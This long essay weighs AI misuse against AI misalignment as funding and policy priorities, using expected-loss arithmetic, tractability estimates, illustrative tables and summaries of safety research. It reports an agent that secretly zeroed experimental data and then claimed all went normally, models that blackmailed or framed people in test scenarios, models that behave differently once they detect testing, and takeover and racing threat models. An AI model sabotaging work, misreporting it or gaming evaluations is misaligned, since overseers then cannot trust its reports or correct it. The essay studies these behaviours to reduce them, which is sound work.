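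If well-aligned AI could keep later risks very low, getting through its development safely would secure an enormous future, and the case for preventing existential misalignment would be much stronger. So would the case for preventing existential misuse, since F is the same whichever risk destroys it. But an AI able to prevent every later disaster might have to police everyone, which is uncomfortably close to MacAskill and Assadi's world government. If the risk never falls, present deaths make up more of the total loss, which favours work on misuse that kills many people without ending civilisation.

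### Counting only people alive today

Some philosophers would give F no weight however long the future might be. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) describes the position that human extinction, all else equal, makes things neither better nor worse. On this view, we should do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Killing 8.2 billion people would still be terrible, but Parfit's 99% war would be nearly as bad as extinction.

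This position prioritises whichever risk is likely to kill more people soon, which on many estimates is misuse. An AI takeover could still be harmful on this view even if it killed no one, because the people living under it would exist and their lives could go badly. Others think F might be negative because the future could contain more suffering than happiness. For them, a cruel permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction, so preventing human takeover becomes a higher priority.

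Governments can justify a good deal of work on both risks without settling any of this. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply the cost-benefit method that American agencies already use for road safety. They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation runs as follows:

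- With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of dying falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, so the measures pass the test without counting foreigners or future generations. The weakest assumption is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as plausible but do not derive. The measures would break even at about 0.06 points.

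Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to use the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For instance, a government might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would not accept that, and Shulman and Thornley think policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as longtermist policy would.

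Shulman and Thornley's method tends to favour work on misuse. Human extinction counts only about 1.6 times as much as a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, and a takeover that kills nobody does not count at all. At a discount rate of 7%, a death in 30 years counts for about an eighth of a death today, which gives existing dangers more weight relative to those from AI systems that nobody has built. Work against engineered pandemics also helps against natural ones. By their figures, the United States could justify spending $32 billion a year just to cut the yearly chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 by 0.2 percentage points. Misalignment could still rank higher if it is likely enough to kill billions of people within a few decades.

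### Tiny chances of vast losses

When F is enormous, minimizing expected loss can mean giving up large and nearly certain benefits for tiny chances of saving the future. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* describes a person who can either prevent up to 10,000 deaths or cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. With 10¹⁶ possible future people, the cut is worth 100 million lives on average, or 10,000 times as much as preventing 10,000 deaths, even though it will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

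Philosophers call it "fanaticism" when tiny chances of vast gains decide a choice in this way. One way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of 100 billion very happy people, free and at peace, and observe that few of us would trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If F were worth less than 10¹² present lives, preventing the 10,000 deaths would be the better choice. MacAskill and Assadi object that, under such a limit, the importance of our actions would depend on how much good exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. A low limit brings the severity weight closer to the ratio of present deaths, so if q is very small, it favours prioritising misuse.

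Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold is simpler, but the result depends on how people divide up their decisions. Suppose each of a thousand grants would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. Together they would cut it by 1 in 10,000, which may be worth funding, but a funder who judges them one at a time might reject them all. Applying the threshold to the whole risk avoids this problem. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.38% from AI, so a threshold of 0.1% would exclude the pathogen risk but keep the AI risk.

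Another objection comes from aversion to ambiguity, a reluctance to act on poorly known odds. Thorstad lists it among the reasons someone might give for rejecting long-shot attempts to prevent existential catastrophe. This aversion favours work on misuse catastrophes that leave survivors over work on AI takeover, where the evidence is thinner.

These objections have much less force if the chance of an existential catastrophe is several percent. People routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters without being considered fanatical. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% for misalignment can reject every argument that relies on tiny probabilities and still think that reducing the risk deserves a great deal of money.

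## How much each risk can be reduced

Working on misuse may do more good than working on misalignment even if misalignment has the larger expected loss. The value of extra effort is the expected loss multiplied by the fraction of it that the effort removes. If the expected loss from misalignment is four times as large, a grant does more good on misuse whenever the fraction of misuse risk it would remove is more than four times the fraction of misalignment risk it would remove.

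### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders often split this value into three factors. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the framework, Holden Karnofsky first developed the split around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the factors formally for 80,000 Hours in late 2014:

- importance: good done per percentage point of the problem solved
- tractability: percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources
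- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources per extra dollar or person

Multiplying them gives the good done per extra dollar or person. Tractability usually means how far a given amount of extra effort would reduce a risk. That depends partly on the size of the field, because an extra $1 million is a large increase for a small field and a tiny one for a big field. The usual meaning therefore combines Cotton-Barratt's narrower definition of tractability with neglectedness. All the figures below are invented.

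| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 million deaths | 40 million deaths |
| Importance: deaths prevented by removing 1% of the risk | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Current yearly spending | $200 million | $500 million |
| Neglectedness: increase from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Tractability: share of the risk removed by a 1% increase | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Expected deaths prevented by an extra $1 million | 5,000 | 1,600 |

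Misuse is a quarter of the size of misalignment here, but money spent on it does three times as much good.

Neglectedness matters because the first people in a field usually take the most promising projects, leaving harder ones for those who come later. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. Some problems also don't have diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each dollar removes about as much as the last.

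Returns can increase as more work is done. If nine of ten companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, an attacker can go to the tenth, so persuading the last company may be worth more than persuading the other nine. A funder who has estimated what a particular grant would achieve should not also multiply by neglectedness, since the estimate already reflects how much others have done.

The same essay argues that problems rarely differ in tractability, in Cotton-Barratt's sense, by more than a factor of 100. If that holds here, a risk with 1,000 times the expected loss of another would be better to work on unless it already received far more money. Tractability is therefore most likely to determine the choice between misuse and misalignment for people who think the two risks have fairly similar expected losses.

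### Money and people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work. This total is of limited use for comparing the two risks because AI safety includes work on both.

Some grants are easier to assign to one of the two risks. In February 2026, the UK government said that more than £27 million was available for alignment research, supporting 60 projects in eight countries (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. On the misuse side, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years to address security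 risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, including attacks on power grids and hospitals.

Each of these figures covers only part of its field, and none includes what AI companies spend on their own models. The total for misuse also depends on what an analyst counts. Disease surveillance and hospital preparedness reduce the harm from an engineered pandemic, but governments pay for them mainly because of natural diseases. If AI-specific work on misuse received $100 million a year and relevant public health work received $10 billion, including the public health work would make misuse look about a hundred times less neglected. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking how short of money a particular project is, such as a system for screening DNA orders.

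Spending could soon be much higher. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that another $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving depended on two stock market listings. One of them, Anthropic's, has since gone ahead. Even 1% of that money would be $400 million a year, more than all the grants above combined.

Funding for AI safety may not last, because many donors' wealth depends on AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people familiar with the field how likely these companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one guessed the chance was above 10%. Another suggested that safety funding would matter much less in that case anyway, presumably because dangerous AI would be further off.

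Neglected work can also be hard to fund. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires. The law requires charities to work under the Communist Party's leadership, and the rules make it difficult to support independent organisations. More funding for Chinese researchers might achieve a great deal, but foreign donors may have no good way to provide it.

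### Stopping misuse

Defenders have several chances to stop a biological attack. Attackers need advice from an AI model, then DNA and equipment, and then enough time for the disease to spread before anyone responds. 80,000 Hours lists measures for the early stages, including access controls on dangerous capabilities, screening of DNA orders, and AI systems that look for suspicious purchases or laboratory activity. If four independent measures each stopped half of all attacks, one attack in 16 would get past them all.

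Developers already have good safeguards for closed models, whose weights they keep private. In the *Harvard Gazette*, Casper describes filtering hazardous biology out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and watching for users who keep asking about biological hazards. He thinks these safeguards together make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so. State-of-the-art refusal training can take more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another method, which confines knowledge with dangerous uses to separate parts of a model that its developer can switch off.

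The experts who forecast AI-enabled epidemics thought that safeguards and a DNA screening law would together remove about two-thirds of the risk. This is only an opinion about the measures' combined effect, but few estimates for misalignment are even that specific.

General defences work no matter which AI model the attackers used. Suppose the number of people infected with a new disease doubles every four days. A surveillance system that detects the outbreak 12 days sooner lets doctors respond when there are only an eighth as many cases. The same system helps against natural diseases, laboratory accidents and pathogens released by a misaligned AI.

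Open-weight models are the biggest difficulty because nobody can recall them. Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can also see who is using it and for what. Casper says that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, already has about 15,000 uncensored ones. Casper also estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones.

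If open models stay about six months behind the newest closed model, perfect safeguards on the closed model would delay attackers by about six months. That delay would help a lot if defenders used it. They could use it more easily against cyberattacks than against diseases, because biological defences take longer to put in place.

Misuse is also harder to prevent when there are many possible attackers. If 100 groups each make an attempt and defenders stop each one with 99% probability, their chance of stopping all 100 is only 37%. Safeguards with this success rate can still prevent many deaths, but they would be inadequate against a weapon that could end civilisation in a single use.

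Most of these measures also work only against outsiders. A president who already commands military AI does not need to get around a chatbot's refusals, and the head of an AI company may be able to turn off its monitoring. Preventing human takeover depends more on courts, legislatures and divided authority within companies, and there is little evidence about how much an extra $10 million would strengthen any of these. The claim that misuse is more tractable is therefore much stronger for terrorism and crime than for seizures of power.

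### Training models to behave

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, so a better training method could protect much of the world if those companies adopted it. Researchers can also study misbehaviour in current models long before any model could take over a country. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, an agent objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory. It secretly replaced some data with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally.

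Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so their results don't show how often agents fail in real use. But researchers can rerun a simulation like theirs, change the details and test a remedy.

Anthropic researchers had some success with this approach in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.

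| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice examples needed only 1/28 as much text as the larger set above. They also resembled the tests much less, because in them a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit, which suggests that it learned something more general than how to pass those tests.

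Training directly on similar scenarios was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can remove the signs of misalignment without removing much of the misalignment.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May result can still hold, because some training can carry over even if most does not. But given these limits, analysts should not treat the fall from 22% to 1% as an estimate of how far training reduces the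 risk of an AI takeover.

Another experiment suggests why it is hard to predict what will carry over. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could still develop different values, depending on the documents they were trained on first. This gives developers another way to influence a model's values, but it also shows that the same good examples can fit more than one set of values.

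AI may speed up this research. According to the German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an automated system had devised and tested training methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour and improved results for all ten. Each improvement was measured on a benchmark for that one kind of misbehaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues found that success on such benchmarks could be misleading. If automated research can also find methods that work more broadly, a shortage of human researchers will matter much less.

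### Whether the tests can be trusted

Estimates of how well alignment training works depend on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

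Test awareness does not always make a model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use.

Larger models may also be better behaved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, noted in December 2026 that scores on the company's automated misalignment test fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, adds his caution that models' greater awareness of testing makes this trend harder to interpret. Lindsey worries that models increasingly solve problems without writing out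 their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch a bad plan by reading it.

The most serious doubt is whether any test resembles the situation that matters most, in which an AI could escape human control. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. An AI that cannot escape has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are. The first one that could escape might act differently, and people might not get another chance to correct it.

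This doubt makes misalignment risk harder to reduce, but work on it can still be worthwhile. Suppose a training method removes 95% of failures in tests and has a one in five chance of working equally well in the decisive situation, but otherwise does nothing there. On average it would remove 19% of the risk, a very large return on almost any realistic budget. A funder would still have to ask whether companies would have developed the method anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to fix misbehaviour that customers notice, so outside money probably adds more when it funds work on failures that might appear only in later models.

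### Learning from smaller disasters

A recoverable disaster can lead people to prevent a worse one. Suppose a pandemic started by terrorists kills 1 million people, and governments respond with defences that reduce the chance of a later pandemic that kills 1 billion people from 2% to 1%. The response prevents 10 million expected deaths, ten times as many as the first pandemic caused. Governments could also build the same defences before any attack and save the first million people too.

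People can learn more from past incidents for some kinds of misuse than for others. Companies suffer cyberattacks constantly and can see which defences fail. Biological attacks are so rare that defenders have little to study, and a successful human takeover could put the people responsible in charge of any investigation. People may be able to learn more from misalignment incidents than critics expect, since AI agents have already attacked real systems without gaining lasting control of anything. Those lessons are less useful if a more capable AI would fail in a different way.

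People sometimes learn a crude lesson from a disaster. The philanthropist Cari Tuna, whose foundation funds AI safety, says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that early nuclear accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, which also slowed progress against climate change. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could similarly bring unpredictable and heavy-handed rules. Casper and colleagues study such an attack partly to work out a better response in advance, so that governments could prevent a repeat.

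The 2026 incidents show that a warning can get attention without a catastrophe. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi describes how lawmakers sought urgent briefings after the attack on Hugging Face and a widely publicised resignation. Polling quoted in the post shows that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd among 39 issues. Such attention may fade before governments turn it into laws or budgets.

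People are also more likely to ignore a warning that has a harmless explanation. If an agent breaks out of a badly secured test environment, its developer can secure the environment without changing the agent's aims. Training the model never to repeat that exact behaviour could make things worse by removing the next warning. This is a good reason to keep some tests out of training, even though the model will score worse on them.

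### When to work on each risk

If misuse is likely to cause its greatest harm before misalignment does, there is a case for working on misuse first. Money spent in 2032 cannot prevent a pandemic in 2029, but it may still reduce the risk of an AI takeover in 2040. Researchers in 2032 will also have more advanced models to study, and work on the later dangers can only help if society gets through the earlier ones.

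In an invented example, misuse has an expected loss of 10 million deaths, all within five years, and misalignment has an expected loss of 30 million, all after that. A funder can make one grant now and another in five years. A misuse grant made now removes 2% of the misuse risk. A misalignment grant removes 1% of the misalignment risk if made now. If made in five years, it removes 1.5%, or only 1% if the funder has already paid for the easiest work.

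| Grant now | Grant in five years | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misalignment | 200,000 + 450,000 = 650,000 |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | 300,000 + 300,000 = 600,000 |
| Misalignment | Misuse | 300,000 + 0 = 300,000 |

In this example, the funder should start with misuse, even though it is the smaller risk and a single grant made today would do more good on misalignment. This order depends on being able to postpone alignment work without losing much of its benefit. If early research takes years to produce usable methods, a misalignment grant now might remove 2% of the risk. Spending both grants on misalignment would then prevent 900,000 expected deaths, and the funder should start with misalignment. The funder should also start with misalignment if AI advances so quickly that takeover becomes a danger within the five years.

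### Measures that reduce both risks

A funder can avoid part of this choice by supporting work that reduces both risks. Stronger security around a model's weights makes it harder for criminals to steal them and for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Simulations like those of Lynch and colleagues can catch misalignment and show whether an agent will help a dishonest user. In one, an agent helped a company founder conceal a suspicious payment from investors.

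Outside audits can also cover both risks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft US law from June 2026 that would require leading developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate. The draft would also give the federal centre that tests AI models $100 million a year. Kaplan has proposed auditors who work inside AI companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor. An audit does little if the company can ignore the result, and the June draft apparently would not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations.

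Incident reporting lets one company learn from another's mistakes. In October 2026, a new US government body, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered work on a reporting system and commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A reporting system that covers all three areas would be useful even when investigators cannot yet tell whether a person or an AI caused an incident.

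A measure that reduces both risks is worth the sum of the two reductions, as long as scenarios that need both misuse and misalignment are counted only once. With the invented figures from the first table, $1 million prevents 5,000 expected deaths if spent on reducing misuse and 1,600 if spent on reducing misalignment. Suppose the same amount spent on security removes 0.03% of misuse risk and 0.003% of misalignment risk. It would prevent 3,000 + 1,200 = 4,200 expected deaths, fewer than the 5,000 prevented by work on misuse alone.

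If the expected loss from misalignment were 200 million deaths instead of 40 million, the order would change. The security work would prevent 9,000 deaths, the work on misalignment 8,000, and the work on misuse still 5,000. A shared measure can be a good choice for a funder who is unsure which risk is larger, though it is not always the best one.

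## Combining the estimates into a decision

An analyst who has a probability, a severity, a chance of recovery and a tractability figure for each risk can combine them with simple arithmetic. The inputs in this example are invented, and both risks cover the same period:

- Misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. If that happens, there is a 0.1% chance that humanity never recovers.
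- Misalignment has a 1% chance of causing an AI takeover that kills all 8.2 billion people.

A funder has a budget that would remove either 20% of the misuse risk or 0.1% of the misalignment risk.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 million | 82 million |
| Existential risk | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected deaths the budget prevents | 200,000 | 82,000 |
| Existential risk the budget removes | 0.002 points | 0.001 points |

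Misalignment is 82 times as large a risk as misuse on one measure and 100 times as large on the other, but spending the money on reducing misuse does more good by both measures.

The result depends on the assumption that the budget would remove 0.1% of the misalignment risk. If it could remove about 0.24%, spending it on misalignment would prevent as many deaths as spending it on misuse. The two options would reduce existential risk equally at 0.2%. Between 0.2% and 0.24%, spending on misuse would save more people alive today, but spending on misalignment would reduce existential risk more.

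The example also assumes that the share of misuse risk the money removes is 200 times as large as the share of misalignment risk it removes if spent there instead.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others as they were. The figures show what the budget would achieve if the funder spent it all on one risk.

| Change | Deaths prevented: misuse / misalignment | Existential risk removed, in points: misuse / misalignment |
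|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 / 82,000 | 0.002 / 0.001 |
| Takeover has a 3% chance, not 1% | 200,000 / 246,000 | 0.002 / 0.003 |
| Misuse has a 3% chance, not 10% | 60,000 / 82,000 | 0.0006 / 0.001 |
| Misuse kills 1 million, not 10 million | 20,000 / 82,000 | 0.002 / 0.001 |
| Recovery fails in 0.01% of cases, not 0.1% | 200,000 / 82,000 | 0.0002 / 0.001 |
| The takeover is permanent but kills nobody | 200,000 / 0 | 0.002 / 0.001 |

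Modest changes to either probability shift both measures in favour of misalignment. A change to the death toll or the chance of recovery makes the two measures disagree, so the funder needs a severity weight to choose. For example, in the row where recovery almost never fails, misalignment is the better choice if the lost future is worth more than about 15 billion present lives.

The bloodless takeover again adds nothing to expected deaths. The existential figures stay the same if the analyst thinks a future under AI rule would be worthless. If the analyst thinks that future would lose only 30% of its value, work on misalignment removes the equivalent of 0.0003 points of existential risk.

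### When lowering one risk raises the other

Many decisions are harder than the funder's because they reduce one risk and increase the other. Comparing the two effects requires multiplying each change in probability by the severity of the outcome. The current size of each risk does not affect the comparison.

Suppose a new training method would cut the chance of the deadly takeover from 1% to 0.9%, but also make AI systems more useful to terrorists and raise the chance of the misuse catastrophe from 10% to 12%. The method would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths (0.1% of 8.2 billion) and cause 200,000 (2% of 10 million), so it looks well worth adopting.

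Suppose instead that the method makes human takeover 2 percentage points more likely, and that one human takeover in five would be permanent. The method then adds 0.4 percentage points of existential risk and removes 0.1, so the developer should reject it. To apply the rule, a developer needs to know which kind of misuse a method increases.

### The alignment tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this conflict for AGI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work and could dominate humanity if it tried. They start from an apparent dilemma in which both failing and succeeding at alignment lead to disaster.

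If alignment fails, the AGI has aims that nobody intended. Power and resources help with almost any aim, so it has a reason to take them from people. If alignment succeeds, the AGI does what some person or group wants, and they could use it to take over the world. They could hardly do this with a misaligned AGI, because they could not trust it to carry out a long plan.

Critics doubt that a misaligned AGI would go as far as a takeover. Sharadin argues that a moderate amount of power often serves an aim about as well as an extreme amount, and that disempowering humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system so much more capable than people, and that more power always helps with an open-ended aim such as maximising pleasure. Others suggest that AGI might follow a loose collection of habits from its training rather than maximise a single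 aim. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that such a system could still plan, and they think training could reward power-seeking habits. They concede that a system that follows habits, or has limited aims, may be less dangerous.

The claim that alignment leads to misuse faces a different objection, which is that misuse depends on whom the AGI serves. An AGI aligned with everyone would not help one group subjugate the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this and conclude that alignment does not by definition imply misuse. But they doubt that aligning an AGI with everyone would protect people in practice, because someone else could use the same techniques to give the AGI new aims.

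| Technique | Intended use | How it could help misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest or helpful | Someone with the weights can make it less honest in the same way |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | It makes the model more helpful to malicious users too, and retraining can remove refusals |
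| Constitutional AI | Replaces most of the human ratings with an AI's | Its inventors acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to train |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction and shutdown | Whoever can correct the system can also repurpose it |

The argument is strong for designers, who can apply all of these techniques freely. It is weaker for ordinary users, because companies use some of the same techniques to make models refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that users keep getting around the refusals, and that a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous. That is true, but no company would sell such a model, so the practical question is how slightly better alignment would change models that are already helpful. It might also make their refusals more reliable.

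Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the conflict a tradeoff because alignment comes in degrees. An AGI could be aligned well enough not to take over but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Partial alignment could also leave the risk of takeover almost unchanged while letting someone use the system for one catastrophic attack. An AGI that keeps following people's aims as they change is easier to misuse, while one that shares only their current aims can drift into misalignment. They say that only empirical research can establish which kind today's techniques produce.

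They think better alignment might be worth having even if it always made misuse more likely, depending on how much each risk changed. This is the rule above, but they do not estimate either change. They also recommend work that may avoid the conflict, including training models to behave consistently when someone tries to manipulate them. Many social measures, such as outside risk assessments and steps to reduce competition between developers, would probably lower both risks.

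### Obedient and guarded designs

Designers face the tradeoff most directly when they decide how obedient a system should be. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. It describes as unsolved the problem of building an agent that both accepts legitimate correction and resists misuse.

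Until someone solves it, a developer may have to choose between imperfect designs, such as these invented ones.

| | Obedient design | Guarded design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI takeover | 1% | 1.5% |
| Chance of human takeover | 3% | 1% |
| Existential risk if every takeover is permanent | 4% | 2.5% |
| Existential risk if only one human takeover in five is permanent | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The guarded design is better if more than a quarter of human takeovers would be permanent. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, parts of which appear in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), treat AI and human takeovers alike. They list among the most catastrophic outcomes a global takeover either by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's or by a group of people who seize power illegitimately, and they mention Anthropic and its employees as a possible group. A developer who holds that view should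 lean towards the guarded design here.

A guarded system also has to recognise which authority is legitimate. This is easy when a stranger asks it for a weapon, but much harder when two governments each claim the right to correct the system after a disputed election.

### Racing to keep AI out of the wrong hands

A developer that worries mostly about misuse and trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to build powerful AI before they do. *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, a forum post from 2023, describes this reasoning and points out that racing leaves less time to make the AI safe.

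In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that calling the race suicidal would persuade anyone. He thought a developer might conclude that racing adds 0.03% to the risk of doom for every 1% it adds to the developer's share of the future. At that rate, racing is worthwhile if a rival's future would be more than 3% worse than the developer's own. Christiano was criticising a slogan and did not recommend racing, but his example shows how a person could accept that AI is dangerous and still want to go faster.

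Countries can reason the same way. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic CEO Amodei, describes a conflict between building AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. It proposes denying those states advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would let it slow down when safety required it.

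*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies several weak points in Aschenbrenner's plan. China might start a war before the United States could use its lead. The US government might not use the lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. An American monopoly could also put a dictator in power in the United States. Amodei shares this last worry and warns that tools for fighting autocracies can create tyranny in the countries that build them.

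In an invented example, racing cuts the chance that a rival gains lasting dominance from 10% to 6%, but raises the chance of AI takeover from 3% to 5%. Racing is worthwhile if the rival's dominance would be more than half as bad as an AI takeover. If racing also adds a 1% chance of a dictatorship at home that is as bad as the rival's, the threshold rises to two-thirds. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the 4-point benefit is too high, and racing might provoke China to compete.

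*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) analyses the choice as a game between two countries. The table shows one country's payoffs, and only their order matters. Where there are two numbers, the first is the payoff according to people who favour racing, and the second is the paper's revision.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

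With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a race between both countries because it makes several catastrophes more likely, including AI takeover and nuclear war. If AI develops twice as fast, for instance, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next arrives. They lower the value of racing alone because a rival could steal the model's weights or sabotage the project, so a lead may not bring dominance.

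After these changes, racing no longer helps a country whose rival holds back. But if the rival races, racing still beats holding back by 1 to 0, so the revised numbers alone do not make restraint the better policy. The case for restraint relies on influencing the rival, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue deterrence and verified agreements could do. They also set aside the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's dominance. If it is, a race between the two countries could be worth less than losing, in which case holding back would be better even against a rival that races. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race.

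Restricting a rival's access to chips does better under the rule than speeding up at home, because it can lower the risk from the rival without shortening the time for safety work. It loses that advantage if the country never uses its lead for safety work, or if the rival responds by racing harder.

### The cost of going slowly

Slower AI progress gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but it may also give attackers more time. Dickens argues in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* that the biological danger from faster research lasts until AI is powerful enough to end it, so a slow transition prolongs the danger. Biological risk is therefore lowest in the futures where AI advances fastest, but those futures also leave the least time to prevent AI takeover.

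Suppose the dangerous period lasts five years if AI advances quickly and fifteen if it advances slowly, and that going slowly cuts the chance of AI takeover from 5% to 3%. Going slowly then lowers the total risk unless biological misuse carries an existential risk of more than about 0.2% a year. Righetti's model gave roughly a 1% yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic once AI helps science graduates, so about one in five such epidemics would have to be existential to reach that threshold. Very few estimates are that high, so Dickens's point is a real argument against going slowly but probably not a decisive one.

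Dickens also rejects speeding up as a remedy. An AI could end the biological danger only by controlling what people do with their knowledge, and a century of biological progress in a decade would leave governments little time to respond to each new threat. Unlike slow progress, a complete halt would stop AI from adding to what attackers know.

One reader replied that people can choose more than speed. Developers could also steer AI towards monitoring for dangerous research, which would lower the yearly risk and make a long transition safer. The reader admitted that this surveillance would need checks on its use.

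### Wide ranges and linked risks

Each calculation so far uses a single number where the evidence supports only a range. Even one person's estimates can vary widely. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% would be a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and as saying on another occasion that the existential threat is really above 50%.

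A wide range can raise the expected loss even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose the analyst in the first example thinks a 0.1%, a 1% and a 10% chance of takeover are equally plausible. The middle value is still 1%, but the average is 3.7%, and expected loss depends on the average. The budget would then prevent about 303,000 deaths if spent on misalignment, compared with 200,000 if spent on misuse. An analyst who enters only best guesses will usually underestimate whichever risk has the longer upper tail.

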